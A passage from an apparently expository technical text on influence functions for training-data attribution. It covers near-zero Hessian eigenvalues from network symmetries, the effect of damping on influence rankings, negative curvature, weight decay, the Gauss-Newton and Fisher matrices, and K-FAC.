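Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, explain why a result about linear networks should carry over to nonlinear ones. They used the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by $1-\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0$ the network is linear, and at $\varepsilon=1$ it is an ordinary ReLU network. They gave the 460-parameter network above the same weights as its teacher network, so that it matched the teacher's outputs exactly, and computed its Hessian there, where $R$ is zero and $H=G$.

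As $\varepsilon$ grew from 0 to 1, the 20 rescaling eigenvalues stayed at zero, and nearly all of the other 380 that started at zero grew in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. To see why the growth is quadratic, let $v$ be a unit vector along a symmetry of the linear network. A small step along $v$ doesn't change the linear part of the output, so the whole response $D_iv$ is of order $\varepsilon$. With squared error, $v^\top Gv$ is proportional to the average squared response, so it is of order $\varepsilon^2$.

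This law doesn't by itself make the eigenvalues small in a ReLU network, where $\varepsilon=1$. For two layers and Gaussian inputs, Kühn and Rosenow show that

$$G=\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2G_{\text{lin}}+\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2G_{\text{abs}},$$

where $G_{\text{abs}}$ belongs to a network that takes absolute values in place of the ReLU. At $\varepsilon=1$ both matrices have weight ¼. They also have the same trace, because the corresponding entries of their output gradients differ at most in sign. But $G_{\text{lin}}$ concentrates its curvature in 60 directions, while $G_{\text{abs}}$ puts some of it into 3 outliers and spreads the rest over hundreds. In the ReLU network, this left 63 large eigenvalues above the bulk, with only a small gap between the two groups.

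The eigenvectors are better evidence that the flat directions come from the symmetries. Kühn and Rosenow measured each eigenvector's overlap with the linear network's flat directions, which is the share of its squared length that lies in the space they span. A random direction would have an overlap of about 0.87. In the ReLU network, overlaps were near 1 for the bulk eigenvectors and near 0 for the leading ones other than the outliers. With three layers of weights, the separation was less clean. The leading eigenvectors' overlaps levelled off near 0.2, and many eigenvalues departed from the $\varepsilon^2$ law before the activation reached the ordinary ReLU.

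Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, also proved a result for nonlinear networks. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error on Gaussian inputs to match a teacher network. With $d$ inputs and $k\le d$ hidden units, the Hessian has $dk$ eigenvalues, and all but roughly a constant multiple of $d$ of them concentrate near zero at several families of non-global minima.

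### Low-variance inputs and a test on CIFAR-10

The remaining source of flatness is the input data. In linear regression the Hessian is the covariance matrix of the (centred) inputs, so an input direction with little variance gives a small eigenvalue. Similarly, changing a network's first-layer weights along an input direction changes the outputs in proportion to the size of the inputs' components in that direction, and the curvature depends on the square of that change. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it have no effect on the training outputs.

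Kühn and Rosenow tested both explanations together on CIFAR-10. Their ReLU network had 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and a softmax over 10 classes, with no biases and 410,880 parameters. They partly whitened the inputs, giving equal variance to the 100 directions of greatest variance, which hold 90% of the total, and leaving the rest with much smaller variance. For comparison, they copied the trained weights into a network without ReLUs and set the small variances to zero. Softmax leaves 9 effective outputs, so the theory predicts $100\times9=900$ directions of high curvature.

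| Directions in the comparison network | Number |
|---|---|
| High curvature | 900 |
| Flat for any input, because of symmetry | 383,232 |
| Flat only because the inputs vary little | 26,748 |

Most of the symmetry directions, 350,336 of them, are changes to the first layer that the later layers cancel out completely.

Kühn and Rosenow computed only the Hessian's 5,000 leading eigenvectors, because storing the full matrix would have taken terabytes. Apart from 9 outliers, the top 900 had almost no overlap with the predicted flat directions, whereas a random direction would have had an overlap of 0.998. The 5,000 eigenvectors covered about 95% of the predicted high-curvature space, compared with 1.2% for a random set of the same size. The other 405,880 eigenvectors cover the remaining 5%, so on average each overlaps with that space about a twentieth as much as a random direction would.

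This is good evidence that the symmetries organize the spectrum of this network, but the network is small and fully connected, and it classified only 53% of test images correctly. Training also had not reached an exact stationary point. When the inputs kept their original variances instead of being whitened, coverage fell to 88% and the spectrum had no visible break at the 900th eigenvalue. Kühn and Rosenow expect the explanation to extend to the fully connected blocks of transformers, but they didn't test one. The only network they tried that wasn't fully connected was a small linear convolutional one, in which the 11 flattest directions matched the 11 that symmetry predicts.

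### Exact zeros of G are harmless

Eigenvalues of $G$ that are exactly zero do no harm, even though an influence score divides by each eigenvalue, because the gradients of the training examples have no component along the corresponding eigenvectors.

Suppose that $Gv=0$, and let $u_i=D_iv$ be the first-order change in the outputs on example $i$. Then

$$0=v^\top Gv=\frac1n\sum_i u_i^\top B_iu_i .$$

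No term in this sum can be negative, so each one is zero. The gradient of example $i$ is $g_i=D_i^\top e_i$, where $e_i$ is the output error, so its component along $v$ is $g_i^\top v=e_i^\top u_i$.

With squared error, $u_i^\top B_iu_i=\|u_i\|^2$. This is zero only if $u_i=0$, and then $g_i^\top v=0$.

With softmax cross-entropy, $u_i^\top B_iu_i$ is the variance of the entries of $u_i$ under the predicted probabilities. Softmax probabilities are all positive, so a variance of zero means that every entry equals the same number $c$. The errors $e_{ia}$ are the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a single 1, and they sum to $1-1=0$. Hence

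$$g_i^\top v=\sum_a e_{ia}\,c=c\sum_a e_{ia}=0.$$

In the sum over eigenvectors, the numerator for $v$ is therefore zero for any query gradient, so one can leave the term out. This also holds with weight decay at an exact stationary point of the penalized loss, because the penalty's gradient cancels the average data gradient there and so the penalty's gradient has no component along $v$ either.

Several papers leave such directions out. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) handles a singular Hessian by holding the parameters fixed along its zero-eigenvalue directions and applying the formula to the rest. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) measures conditioning over only the nonzero eigenvalues of $G$, because gradient-based training effectively doesn't move the parameters along directions with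 zero eigenvalues. *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators* (2026) restricts the calculation to the span of a small batch's gradients, where the Gauss-Newton matrix is small enough to invert exactly.

In floating-point arithmetic, we still have to decide which eigenvalues to treat as zero, because rounding might turn a zero eigenvalue into $10^{-12}$ and a zero gradient component into $10^{-9}$. Dividing the gradient component by the eigenvalue would then give 1,000.

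### Small nonzero eigenvalues do the damage

Let $v$ be a unit eigenvector of $G$ with a small positive eigenvalue $\sigma$. With squared error, the average of $\|u_i\|^2$ over the training set is $\sigma$, so a typical training gradient has a component along $v$ of at most about $\|e_i\|\sqrt\sigma$. No training gradient can have a component along $v$ larger than $\|e_i\|\sqrt{n\sigma}$. For softmax cross-entropy, both limits hold with $\|e_i\|$ replaced by $\sqrt{(1-\pi_{iy})/\pi_{iy}}$, where $\pi_{iy}$ is the predicted probability of the correct label. The limits are loosest for examples whose correct label has a low predicted probability.

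The training component thus shrinks like $\sqrt\sigma$, but the score divides by $\sigma$. If the query were also in the training set, its component would shrink at the same rate, and the term would stay bounded. A new query was not used to compute $G$, so its component need not shrink, and the term can grow like $1/\sqrt\sigma$.

Suppose the query's component is 0.01 and the training example's is $0.1\sqrt\sigma$, where 0.1 is the size of the example's error. At $\sigma=10^{-2}$, the training component and the term are both 0.01. At $\sigma=10^{-8}$, the training component is only $10^{-5}$, but the term is 10. A direction that hardly affects any training prediction can therefore outweigh all the steep directions.

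### Where the proof fails

The proof requires $v$ to be a zero direction of $G$, with $G$ computed on every training example to be scored. A zero eigenvalue of the full Hessian can also come from $R$ cancelling $G$. For example, a network with one weight $w$, output $w^2$ and a single training target of 3 has an error of −2 and a gradient of −4 at $w=1$, while $G=4$ and $R=-4$. The Hessian is zero but the gradient isn't, so the score is infinite. Away from a stationary point, $R$ can also give curvature to the symmetry directions and mix them with others. Multiplying a training gradient by $H^{-1}$ can then produce a component along a zero direction of $G$, which contributes to the dot product with the query gradient. At a stationary point the symmetry directions no longer cause this problem, but $R$ can still cancel $G$ in other directions as long as the network has errors left.

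When $G$ is computed from a subsample, its zero directions are guaranteed to be orthogonal only to the gradients of the examples in that subsample. The gradient of any other example can have a large component along them. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which computes influence over about 600 million parameters, reports that some curvature estimates were numerically well behaved but made little meaningful correction to the geometry. A $G$ built from the gradients of 32 examples would behave like this, because its rank is at most 32 and, after damping, its inverse multiplies every direction outside their span by the same $1/\lambda$. In nearly the whole parameter space, the influence score is then a rescaled dot product of two gradients.

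K-FAC and EK-FAC approximate $G$ layer by layer and have different eigenvectors from $G$. These eigenvectors generally mix the zero directions of $G$ with other directions, as the full Hessian's eigenvectors do, so the proof doesn't apply to either approximation.

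## How damping changes an influence score

Damping replaces the Hessian $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number. The eigenvectors stay the same and every eigenvalue rises by $\lambda$, so the score still splits into one term for each direction:

$$g_q^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_m=\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{(u_k^\top g_q)\,(u_k^\top g_m)}{\sigma_k+\lambda}.$$

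### Damping as a filter

Dividing by $\sigma+\lambda$ instead of $\sigma$ multiplies a term by $\sigma/(\sigma+\lambda)$. For positive $\sigma$ this factor lies between 0 and 1, and it depends only on how $\sigma$ compares with $\lambda$:

| $\sigma/\lambda$ | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Damping hardly changes the terms whose curvature is far above $\lambda$ and greatly shrinks those whose curvature is far below it. The low-curvature directions all get a weight of about $1/\lambda$, so the score is much less sensitive to errors in tiny eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue of 0.0001 is estimated as 0.001, the undamped weight is wrong by a factor of ten, but with $\lambda=0.1$ the damped weight is 9.90 instead of 9.99. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* derives a similar filter from the dynamics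 of gradient descent, with weights near $1/\sigma$ in directions of high curvature $\sigma$ and near a constant in directions of low curvature.

*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) rewrites the damped score to show how much each direction contributes on average. It measures each gradient component in units of $\sqrt{\sigma_k}$, so that $u_k^\top g=\sqrt{\sigma_k}\,c_k$, and the score becomes

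$$\sum_k\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_k+\lambda}\,c_{q,k}\,c_{m,k}.$$

The derivation assumes that $c_k^2$ averages about 1 in every direction. This is exactly true for training gradients when the curvature matrix is the empirical Fisher. The average self-influence of the training examples is then the sum of the factors $\sigma_k/(\sigma_k+\lambda)$, which equals the number of directions when there is no damping.

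Flat directions are so numerous that they can dominate this sum even when damping heavily suppresses each one. Suppose that 900 directions have curvature 1 and 400,000 have curvature $10^{-5}$. At $\lambda=0.001$, damping removes 99% of each flat term, but the flat directions contribute about 3,960 to the sum and the steep ones only 899. The steep directions contribute more only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.0045, roughly 450 times the curvature of the flat directions. The flat terms can be even larger for a new query, because the query's gradient need not shrink with $\sqrt{\sigma_k}$.

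### Two examples that trade places

Take a model with one steep direction, of curvature 1, and one flat direction, of curvature 0.001. Listing the steep component first, let the query gradient be $(1,\,0.1)$, the gradient of training example A be $(1,\,0)$, and that of example B be $(0.2,\,0.1)$. Their damped scores are

$$\text{A}:\ \frac{1}{1+\lambda},\qquad \text{B}:\ \frac{0.2}{1+\lambda}+\frac{0.01}{0.001+\lambda}.$$

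| $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.20 | 10.2 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 5.20 | 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

Without damping, B scores ten times as high as A, and the flat direction contributes 10 of B's 10.2 points. At $\lambda=0.1$, the flat direction contributes only 0.10, and A scores three times as high as B. The two scores are equal at $\lambda\approx0.012$. This much damping lowers A's score by barely 1%, so damping that is small compared with the steep curvature can reverse the ranking.

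The damped ranking isn't necessarily the better one. With $n$ training examples, the undamped formula predicts that removing B moves the parameters by $100/n$ along the flat direction. If the loss is quadratic over that distance, B is the more influential example and damping hides this. If the quadratic approximation fails well before that distance, the score of 10.2 is an unreliable extrapolation. We can't determine which is the case from the gradients or the eigenvalues.

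With two directions, the order of two examples can change at most once as $\lambda$ grows, but with more directions it can change back. Suppose the curvatures are 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, and that subtracting one example's products of gradient components from another's gives 1, −0.05 and 0.001 respectively. The difference between their scores is then 6 at $\lambda=0$, about −2.6 at $\lambda=0.001$ and about 0.45 at $\lambda=1$, so the order is the same at the smallest and largest of these values but reversed at the middle one.

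### Very weak and very strong damping

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the damped score approaches the undamped one if $H$ is invertible. If $H$ has an eigenvalue of zero, the term for that eigenvalue grows without limit unless one of the two gradients has no component along the corresponding eigenvector.

To see the effect of strong damping, we can multiply the score by $\lambda$, which doesn't change the ranking. Each weight becomes $\lambda/(\sigma_k+\lambda)$, which tends to 1 in every direction as $\lambda$ grows, so the rescaled score approaches the plain dot product $g_q^\top g_m$. For A and B the dot products are 1 and 0.21, and at $\lambda=10$ the ratio of B's score to A's is already about 0.21. Without the rescaling, the scores shrink towards zero, so strong damping preserves only the relative sizes of the dot products.

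Some attribution methods start from this limit. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient similarity on small language models as the special case in which the Hessian is the identity matrix. It also scaled every gradient to unit length, which turns the dot product into a cosine and can change the ranking again. The method TracIn also treats the inverse Hessian as the identity, according to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), but it sums dot products from several checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. Strong damping at the final parameters reproduces only the ranking from that one checkpoint.

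A ranking by dot products does not account for how strongly the other training examples constrain the parameters. Koh and Liang lost this information when they dropped $H^{-1}$ in their task with the digits 1 and 7.

### Negative eigenvalues need a margin

Now change the curvature of the flat direction from 0.001 to −0.01 and keep all the gradients as they were. A's gradient has no component in that direction, so its score follows the same formula as before. B's score changes a great deal:

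| $\lambda$ | Damped curvature | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| 0.009 | −0.001 | 0.99 | −9.80 |
| 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 10.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.29 |

A small $\lambda$ makes matters worse because it moves the negative eigenvalue towards zero. At $\lambda=0.01$ the damped curvature is exactly zero and the matrix has no inverse. At $\lambda=0.011$ the matrix is positive definite, as the derivation requires, but its smallest eigenvalue is only 0.001. B then gets a score of 10.2, the same as in the earlier undamped example, where the flat direction had a curvature of 0.001.

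This is worse than not damping the Hessian at all. Without damping, the negative direction contributes −1 to B's score, while at $\lambda=0.011$ it contributes 10, which depends on how close $\lambda$ is to 0.01. This damping also removes the usual warning signs, because the damped matrix has no negative eigenvalues and no example can have a negative self-influence.

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) derives the minimum requirement for damping from an optimization problem. A damped influence estimate minimizes a quadratic approximation of the loss plus the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\theta\|^2$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters. Without the penalty, a negative eigenvalue lets the objective fall to minus infinity along its eigenvector. A minimum exists if $\lambda$ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative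 eigenvalue, but it can still be far from the trained parameters. At $\lambda=0.011$, the predicted change from removing B is again $100/n$ along the flat direction.

The right margin depends on how much extra weight for negative directions is tolerable. Once $\lambda$ exceeds $|\sigma|$, a negative eigenvalue $\sigma$ gets the weight $1/(\lambda-|\sigma|)$. This exceeds the size of the undamped weight, $1/|\sigma|$, unless $\lambda$ is at least $2|\sigma|$. It is always larger than $1/\lambda$, the weight of a flat direction, so directions of negative curvature count for more than flat or positively curved ones, and the most negative direction counts for the most. The excess over $1/\lambda$ shrinks as $\lambda$ grows, and is 11% at $\lambda=10|\sigma|$. The positive sign is at least consistent with gradient descent, which moves downhill on the upweighted example's loss, but the size of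 the weight comes largely from $\lambda$ rather than the loss.

A margin also protects against errors in the eigenvalue. If the true curvature is −0.0105 instead of −0.01, B's score at $\lambda=0.011$ rises from 10.2 to 20.2, and if it is −0.0115, the score falls to −19.8. At $\lambda=0.1$, the score stays at 0.29 in both cases. Errors of this size are easy to make when the Hessian is estimated from a sample of the training data.

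Damping also makes the inverse easier to compute. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) builds up the inverse by repeated multiplication with $I-\eta(H+\lambda I)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. Each step multiplies the error along each eigenvector by $1-\eta(\sigma+\lambda)$, so the error grows if $\sigma+\lambda$ is negative. With $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0.011$, the factor for the negative direction is 0.999, and reducing the error tenfold takes about 2,300 steps, compared with 25 when $\lambda=0.1$.

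### From optimization to influence functions

Damping came to influence functions from second-order optimization, which uses curvature to choose each training step. In *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, Martens (2010) gives two reasons for replacing $H$ by $H+\lambda I$ in a Newton step. If $H$ is indefinite, the quadratic approximation of the loss may have no minimum. Even when a minimum exists, it may lie too far away for the approximation to be reliable there. The second problem is worst in directions of very low curvature, where undamped steps would be enormous.

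Martens considered a fixed $\lambda$ unworkable because the scale of the curvature changes constantly during training and the quadratic may be more reliable in some places than in others. He therefore adjusted $\lambda$ after each step by comparing the actual fall in the loss with the fall the quadratic predicted. He multiplied $\lambda$ by 3/2 if the ratio of actual to predicted fall was below ¼, and by 2/3 if it was above ¾.

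Koh and Liang cite this paper for conjugate gradients, the iterative solver they used to compute inverse Hessian-vector products. They add a damping term when $H$ has negative eigenvalues. They don't report how negative the eigenvalues were for their unconverged convolutional network, so the only indication that their $\lambda$ of 0.01 was large enough is the correlation of 0.86 between their estimates and the results of further training.

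Damping was carried over from optimization to influence functions without the feedback that Martens relied on. An optimizer takes a step, measures the new loss and corrects $\lambda$ if the prediction was poor. Its next step can also make up for a bad one. An influence calculation predicts a parameter change for each training example but never evaluates the loss at the predicted parameters, so a badly chosen $\lambda$ can't be detected from the calculation alone.

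The value 0.01 is still in use. *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026) adds it in every experiment because the Hessian is not guaranteed to be positive definite, and restricts the calculation to the last layer's parameters. If that layer is linear and the loss is softmax cross-entropy, the outputs are linear in these parameters. The residual term $R$ is then zero, so the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and damping is needed only for flat directions.

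A value such as 0.01 also means little without the scale of the loss. Summing the loss over $n$ examples instead of averaging it multiplies every eigenvalue by $n$, so $\lambda$ must also be multiplied by $n$ to keep the ranking unchanged. With 50,000 examples, a $\lambda$ of 0.01 on the average loss corresponds to 500 on the sum. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) warns that its own damping values apply to the average loss, while those for the public implementation of TRAK apply to the sum. Its default for K-FAC is $10^{-8}$.

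The effect of damping also depends on how the parameters are scaled, even when the function stays the same. Rescaling the two-weight network from $(1,1)$ to $(10,0.1)$ doesn't change its function, but it raises the nonzero eigenvalue of $G$ from 2 to 100.01. At $\lambda=1$, this raises the filter factor for that direction from 0.67 to 0.99.

### Damping and weight decay

Koh and Liang write that damping corresponds to adding L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Both add a constant to every eigenvalue of the curvature matrix. But L2 regularization, $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, penalizes distance from zero, while the quadratic that Koh and Liang use is centred on the trained parameters $\theta^\star$. Bae and colleagues write the damping penalty as $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^\star\|^2$. Its gradient is zero at $\theta^\star$, so it does not change the trained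 model and only limits how far the parameters move when an example is reweighted. Sindlinger and colleagues note that this moves the target of the estimate away from leave-one-out retraining.

Suppose the data loss has curvature 0.001 along one parameter and a minimum at 1. Training with weight decay of $\mu=0.1$ moves the minimum to $0.001/0.101\approx0.01$, which is close to zero. Damping of $\lambda=0.1$ leaves the minimum at 1. The influence calculation divides by 0.101 in both cases, but the gradients come from different models.

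If a model was trained with weight decay, the Hessian should therefore include the weight decay term $\mu$. Any damping $\lambda$ is added to that, giving denominators of $\sigma_k+\mu+\lambda$. Some implementations build the curvature matrix from the data loss alone and leave out $\mu$. Adding a constant equal to $\mu$ then restores the missing part of the true Hessian, and only the amount beyond $\mu$ is damping.

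A model trained to a minimum of its penalized loss may need no damping to make its Hessian positive definite. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) follows ordinary training with a more precise optimizer, L-BFGS, and uses the exact Hessian of the penalized objective. The smallest eigenvalue was positive on each of three datasets: $8.7\times10^{-4}$ with 2,000 training points, $1.1\times10^{-4}$ with 14,265, and $9.6\times10^{-5}$ with a million. Even so, the inverse Hessian gives the direction with the smallest of these eigenvalues a weight of more than 10,000.

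### An error bound for weight decay

Confusing the two terms leads people to misread a well-known error bound. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) studies the effect of removing a whole group of examples from a convex model with weight decay. The paper uses $\lambda$ for the penalty coefficient and sums the loss over examples, so its $\lambda$ equals $n\mu$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient used with the average loss.

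They compare the actual effect of removing the group with the effect predicted by one Newton step that uses the curvature of the remaining examples. For a group of $k$ examples, their bound becomes

$$|\text{actual effect}-\text{Newton effect}|\ \le\ \Big(\frac{k}{n}\Big)^2\frac{C_f\,C_H\,C_\ell^2}{(\sigma_{\min}+\mu)^3}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the average data loss, which is nonnegative because the loss is convex. $C_\ell$ is the length of the largest training gradient, and $C_f$ and $C_H$ limit how fast the measured output and the per-example Hessian can change with the parameters. For a quadratic loss, $C_H$ is zero and the Newton step is exact. Otherwise, doubling $\sigma_{\min}+\mu$ makes the bound eight times smaller.

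An influence estimate has a further error because it keeps the curvature of the removed examples in the Hessian. The size of this error depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue, $\sigma_{\max}$, to $\mu$. When the group consists of identical copies of one example and the measured output is a linear binary classifier's prediction, the Newton effect has the same sign as the influence estimate and is between 1 and $1+\sigma_{\max}/\mu$ times as large. With $\sigma_{\max}=1$ and $\mu=0.01$, it could be up to 101 times as large.

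Koh and colleagues removed 1,700 groups of training examples from each of five real datasets and retrained logistic regression models. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predictions were often far too small. Stronger weight decay reduced the errors and raised the correlation. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the influence estimate is zero but the Newton effect is large, so the high correlations depend on properties of the data that the theory doesn't account for.

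Wang and colleagues cite these results as evidence about the regularization strength in influence functions, but $\lambda$ in their paper is damping. In the 2019 analysis, a larger coefficient produces a different trained model, and removing examples from a strongly penalized model changes it less. Damping shrinks the predicted effect of removal without changing the model or the actual effect. If the loss in the two-direction example is quadratic, removing A raises the query loss by about $1/n$. At $\lambda=10$, the damped prediction is $0.09/n$, and the error approaches the whole effect as $\lambda$ grows further. Stronger damping can still improve the ranking of examples, as Wang and colleagues found in their own experiments, but the 2019 bound gives no reason to expect this.

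## Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix and its factored forms

Damping makes an indefinite Hessian $H$ safe to invert only if its strength $\lambda$ exceeds the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue by a margin that is hard to know in advance. Most current methods avoid this problem by dropping the residual term $R$ from the split $H=G+R$ and inverting $G+\lambda I$. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to weight the data used for activation steering, is a recent example. Like most methods for large models, it then approximates $G$ layer by layer, because $G$ has as many entries as $H$.

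### What the swap fixes and what it leaves

$G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of $G+\lambda I$ is at least $\lambda$. This means that no direction can get a weight above $1/\lambda$, and no training example can have a negative self-influence. In the earlier example, the flat direction had a curvature of −0.01. Suppose that this is the sum of 0.001 from $G$ and −0.011 from $R$. When $\lambda$ rose from 0.009 to 0.011, example B's score went from −9.8 to 10.2 with the damped Hessian. With the damped $G$, it goes from 1.2 to 1.0.

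Replacing the Hessian with $G$ doesn't remove the need for damping, because $G$ is usually singular or nearly so. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, B's score under $G$ rises back to 10.2. Using $G$ also doesn't make the inverse easy to compute. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* tried $G$ on a large vision-language model and found that an iterative solver's error did not shrink reliably even with substantial damping.

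Subtracting the two damped inverses shows exactly how the swap changes a score:

$$g_q^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_m-g_q^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_m=g_q^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}R\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_m .$$

$R$ appears between two inverses, so it matters most where the damped curvature is small. If $R$ adds 0.05 to a curvature of 10, the weight changes by half a percent. In a direction where $G$ is zero and $\lambda=0.1$, the weight is 10 without $R$, 6.7 if $R$ contributes 0.05, and 20 if it contributes −0.05. So $R$ can change a score considerably even when it is tiny compared with the largest eigenvalue of $H$.

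### When G is close to H

$R$ weights the curvature of the network's outputs by the output errors, so it shrinks as the errors do. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the gap between $H$ and $G$ by the size of these errors for a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. If no output's second-derivative matrix has a norm above $C$, the bound for softmax cross-entropy with an averaged loss works out as

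$$\|H-G\|\le\frac{2C}{n}\sum_i(1-\pi_{iy}),$$

where $\pi_{iy}$ is the predicted probability of the correct label. A classifier that gives every correct label a probability of 0.999 has a bound of $0.002\,C$. A language model that gives the next word a probability of 0.2 on average has a bound of $1.6\,C$, which guarantees very little. The true gap can be much smaller, because positive and negative errors partly cancel in $R$.

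*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) describes two further cases. One is the neural tangent kernel regime. When a very wide network is trained with a suitable initialization and a small learning rate, its parameters move so little that its outputs stay close to a linear function of them. The outputs' second derivatives are then close to zero, and so is $R$, even if the errors are large. The width needed to reach this regime depends on the complexity of the data.

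The other case is networks with piecewise-linear activations such as the ReLU. With the other layers fixed, the output of a plain ReLU network is piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer, so its second derivatives within a layer are zero almost everywhere. Only the mixed derivatives between layers can be nonzero, as in the two-weight network.

This matters for methods that treat each layer separately by discarding the blocks of the matrix that couple different layers. For a ReLU network, such a method gets the same result from $H$ as from $G$. The result has no negative eigenvalues, so all the negative curvature in $H$ depends on the discarded blocks. The equality fails for smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent, because they also produce nonzero second derivatives within a layer.

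### The true Fisher and the empirical Fisher

For common losses, $G$ equals the Fisher information matrix, so we can estimate $G$ from ordinary gradients. The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of the loss gradient with itself, over training inputs and labels drawn from the model's own predicted distribution for each input.

With softmax cross-entropy, the output error for a sampled label $c$ is $\pi-\mathbf 1_c$, where $\mathbf 1_c$ has a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. The average outer product of this error over labels drawn from $\pi$ is

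$$\sum_c\pi_c(\pi-\mathbf 1_c)(\pi-\mathbf 1_c)^\top=\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top=B_i ,$$

which is the matrix in the middle of $D_i^\top B_iD_i$. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) gives the general condition: the two matrices agree when the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs have the same average under the model's labels as under the data's. For softmax cross-entropy these derivatives don't depend on the label at all, so the condition always holds.

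The empirical Fisher uses the observed label instead of a sampled one. It looks like a cheap estimate of the true Fisher, but the observed labels don't come from the model. For a binary classifier with a single logit, each example contributes the outer product of its logit gradient with itself, multiplied by a number that depends on the prediction:

| Predicted probability of the observed label | Multiplier in $G$ | Multiplier in the empirical Fisher |
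|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

If the model is right about 99% of the examples to which it gives a probability of 0.99, the second and fourth rows average to the same 0.0099. The empirical Fisher therefore approaches the true one when the model's probabilities match the real label frequencies and data are plentiful. A large network that has memorized its training labels does not meet this condition, because it is right about every training example. Its empirical Fisher then goes to zero, while $G$ approaches $H$ in the cases that Kunstner and colleagues analyse.

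This distorts influence scores in two ways. First, if the empirical Fisher is a hundred times smaller than $G$, the same $\lambda$ damps it a hundred times more strongly relative to its eigenvalues. A smaller $\lambda$ would fix that. Second, the empirical Fisher is not smaller by the same factor in every direction. Badly predicted or mislabelled examples dominate it, so it has high curvature in the directions where those examples have large gradients.

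Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher can differ greatly from the true Fisher even in simple models. In logistic regression, it approximated the true Fisher poorly at the minimum when the data violated the model's assumptions, although the classifier was at least 85% accurate. In a regression on Boston housing data, the parameter updates it produced could point in nearly the opposite direction to those from the true Fisher. These experiments concern optimization, but influence scores also multiply a gradient by the inverse of this matrix. The empirical Fisher doesn't save computation either, since drawing one label per input from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation.

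The empirical Fisher is technically a Gauss-Newton matrix too, if we count the softmax as part of the network, as Sagun and colleagues did. The loss is then the negative logarithm of a probability. Its slope is never zero, so the discarded remainder doesn't vanish as the fit improves, and the reason for using $G$ was that it would.

### K-FAC, one layer at a time

$G$ can be estimated from gradients with little computation, but it is too big to store. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of $G$ has $10^{12}$ entries. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced K-FAC to address this storage problem in training.

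K-FAC first drops every block of $G$ that couples the weights of two different layers. The remaining matrix is block-diagonal, so each layer's block can be inverted separately. The influence score is then a sum of one score per layer.

Within a layer, let $a$ be the vector of inputs, with a 1 appended for the bias, and let $\delta$ be the backpropagated gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, before the activation function, for a sampled label. The gradient of the weight matrix is $\delta a^\top$. Written as one long vector, this is the Kronecker product $a\otimes\delta$, which lists every entry of $a$ multiplied by the whole of $\delta$. The layer's block of $G$ is therefore

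$$G_\ell=\mathbb E\big[(a\otimes\delta)(a\otimes\delta)^\top\big]=\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes\delta\delta^\top\big].$$

K-FAC then assumes that the inputs and the backpropagated gradients are independent, so that the average of the product becomes the product of the averages:

$$G_\ell\approx A\otimes S .$$

Here $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$, and $S$ is the average of $\delta\delta^\top$.

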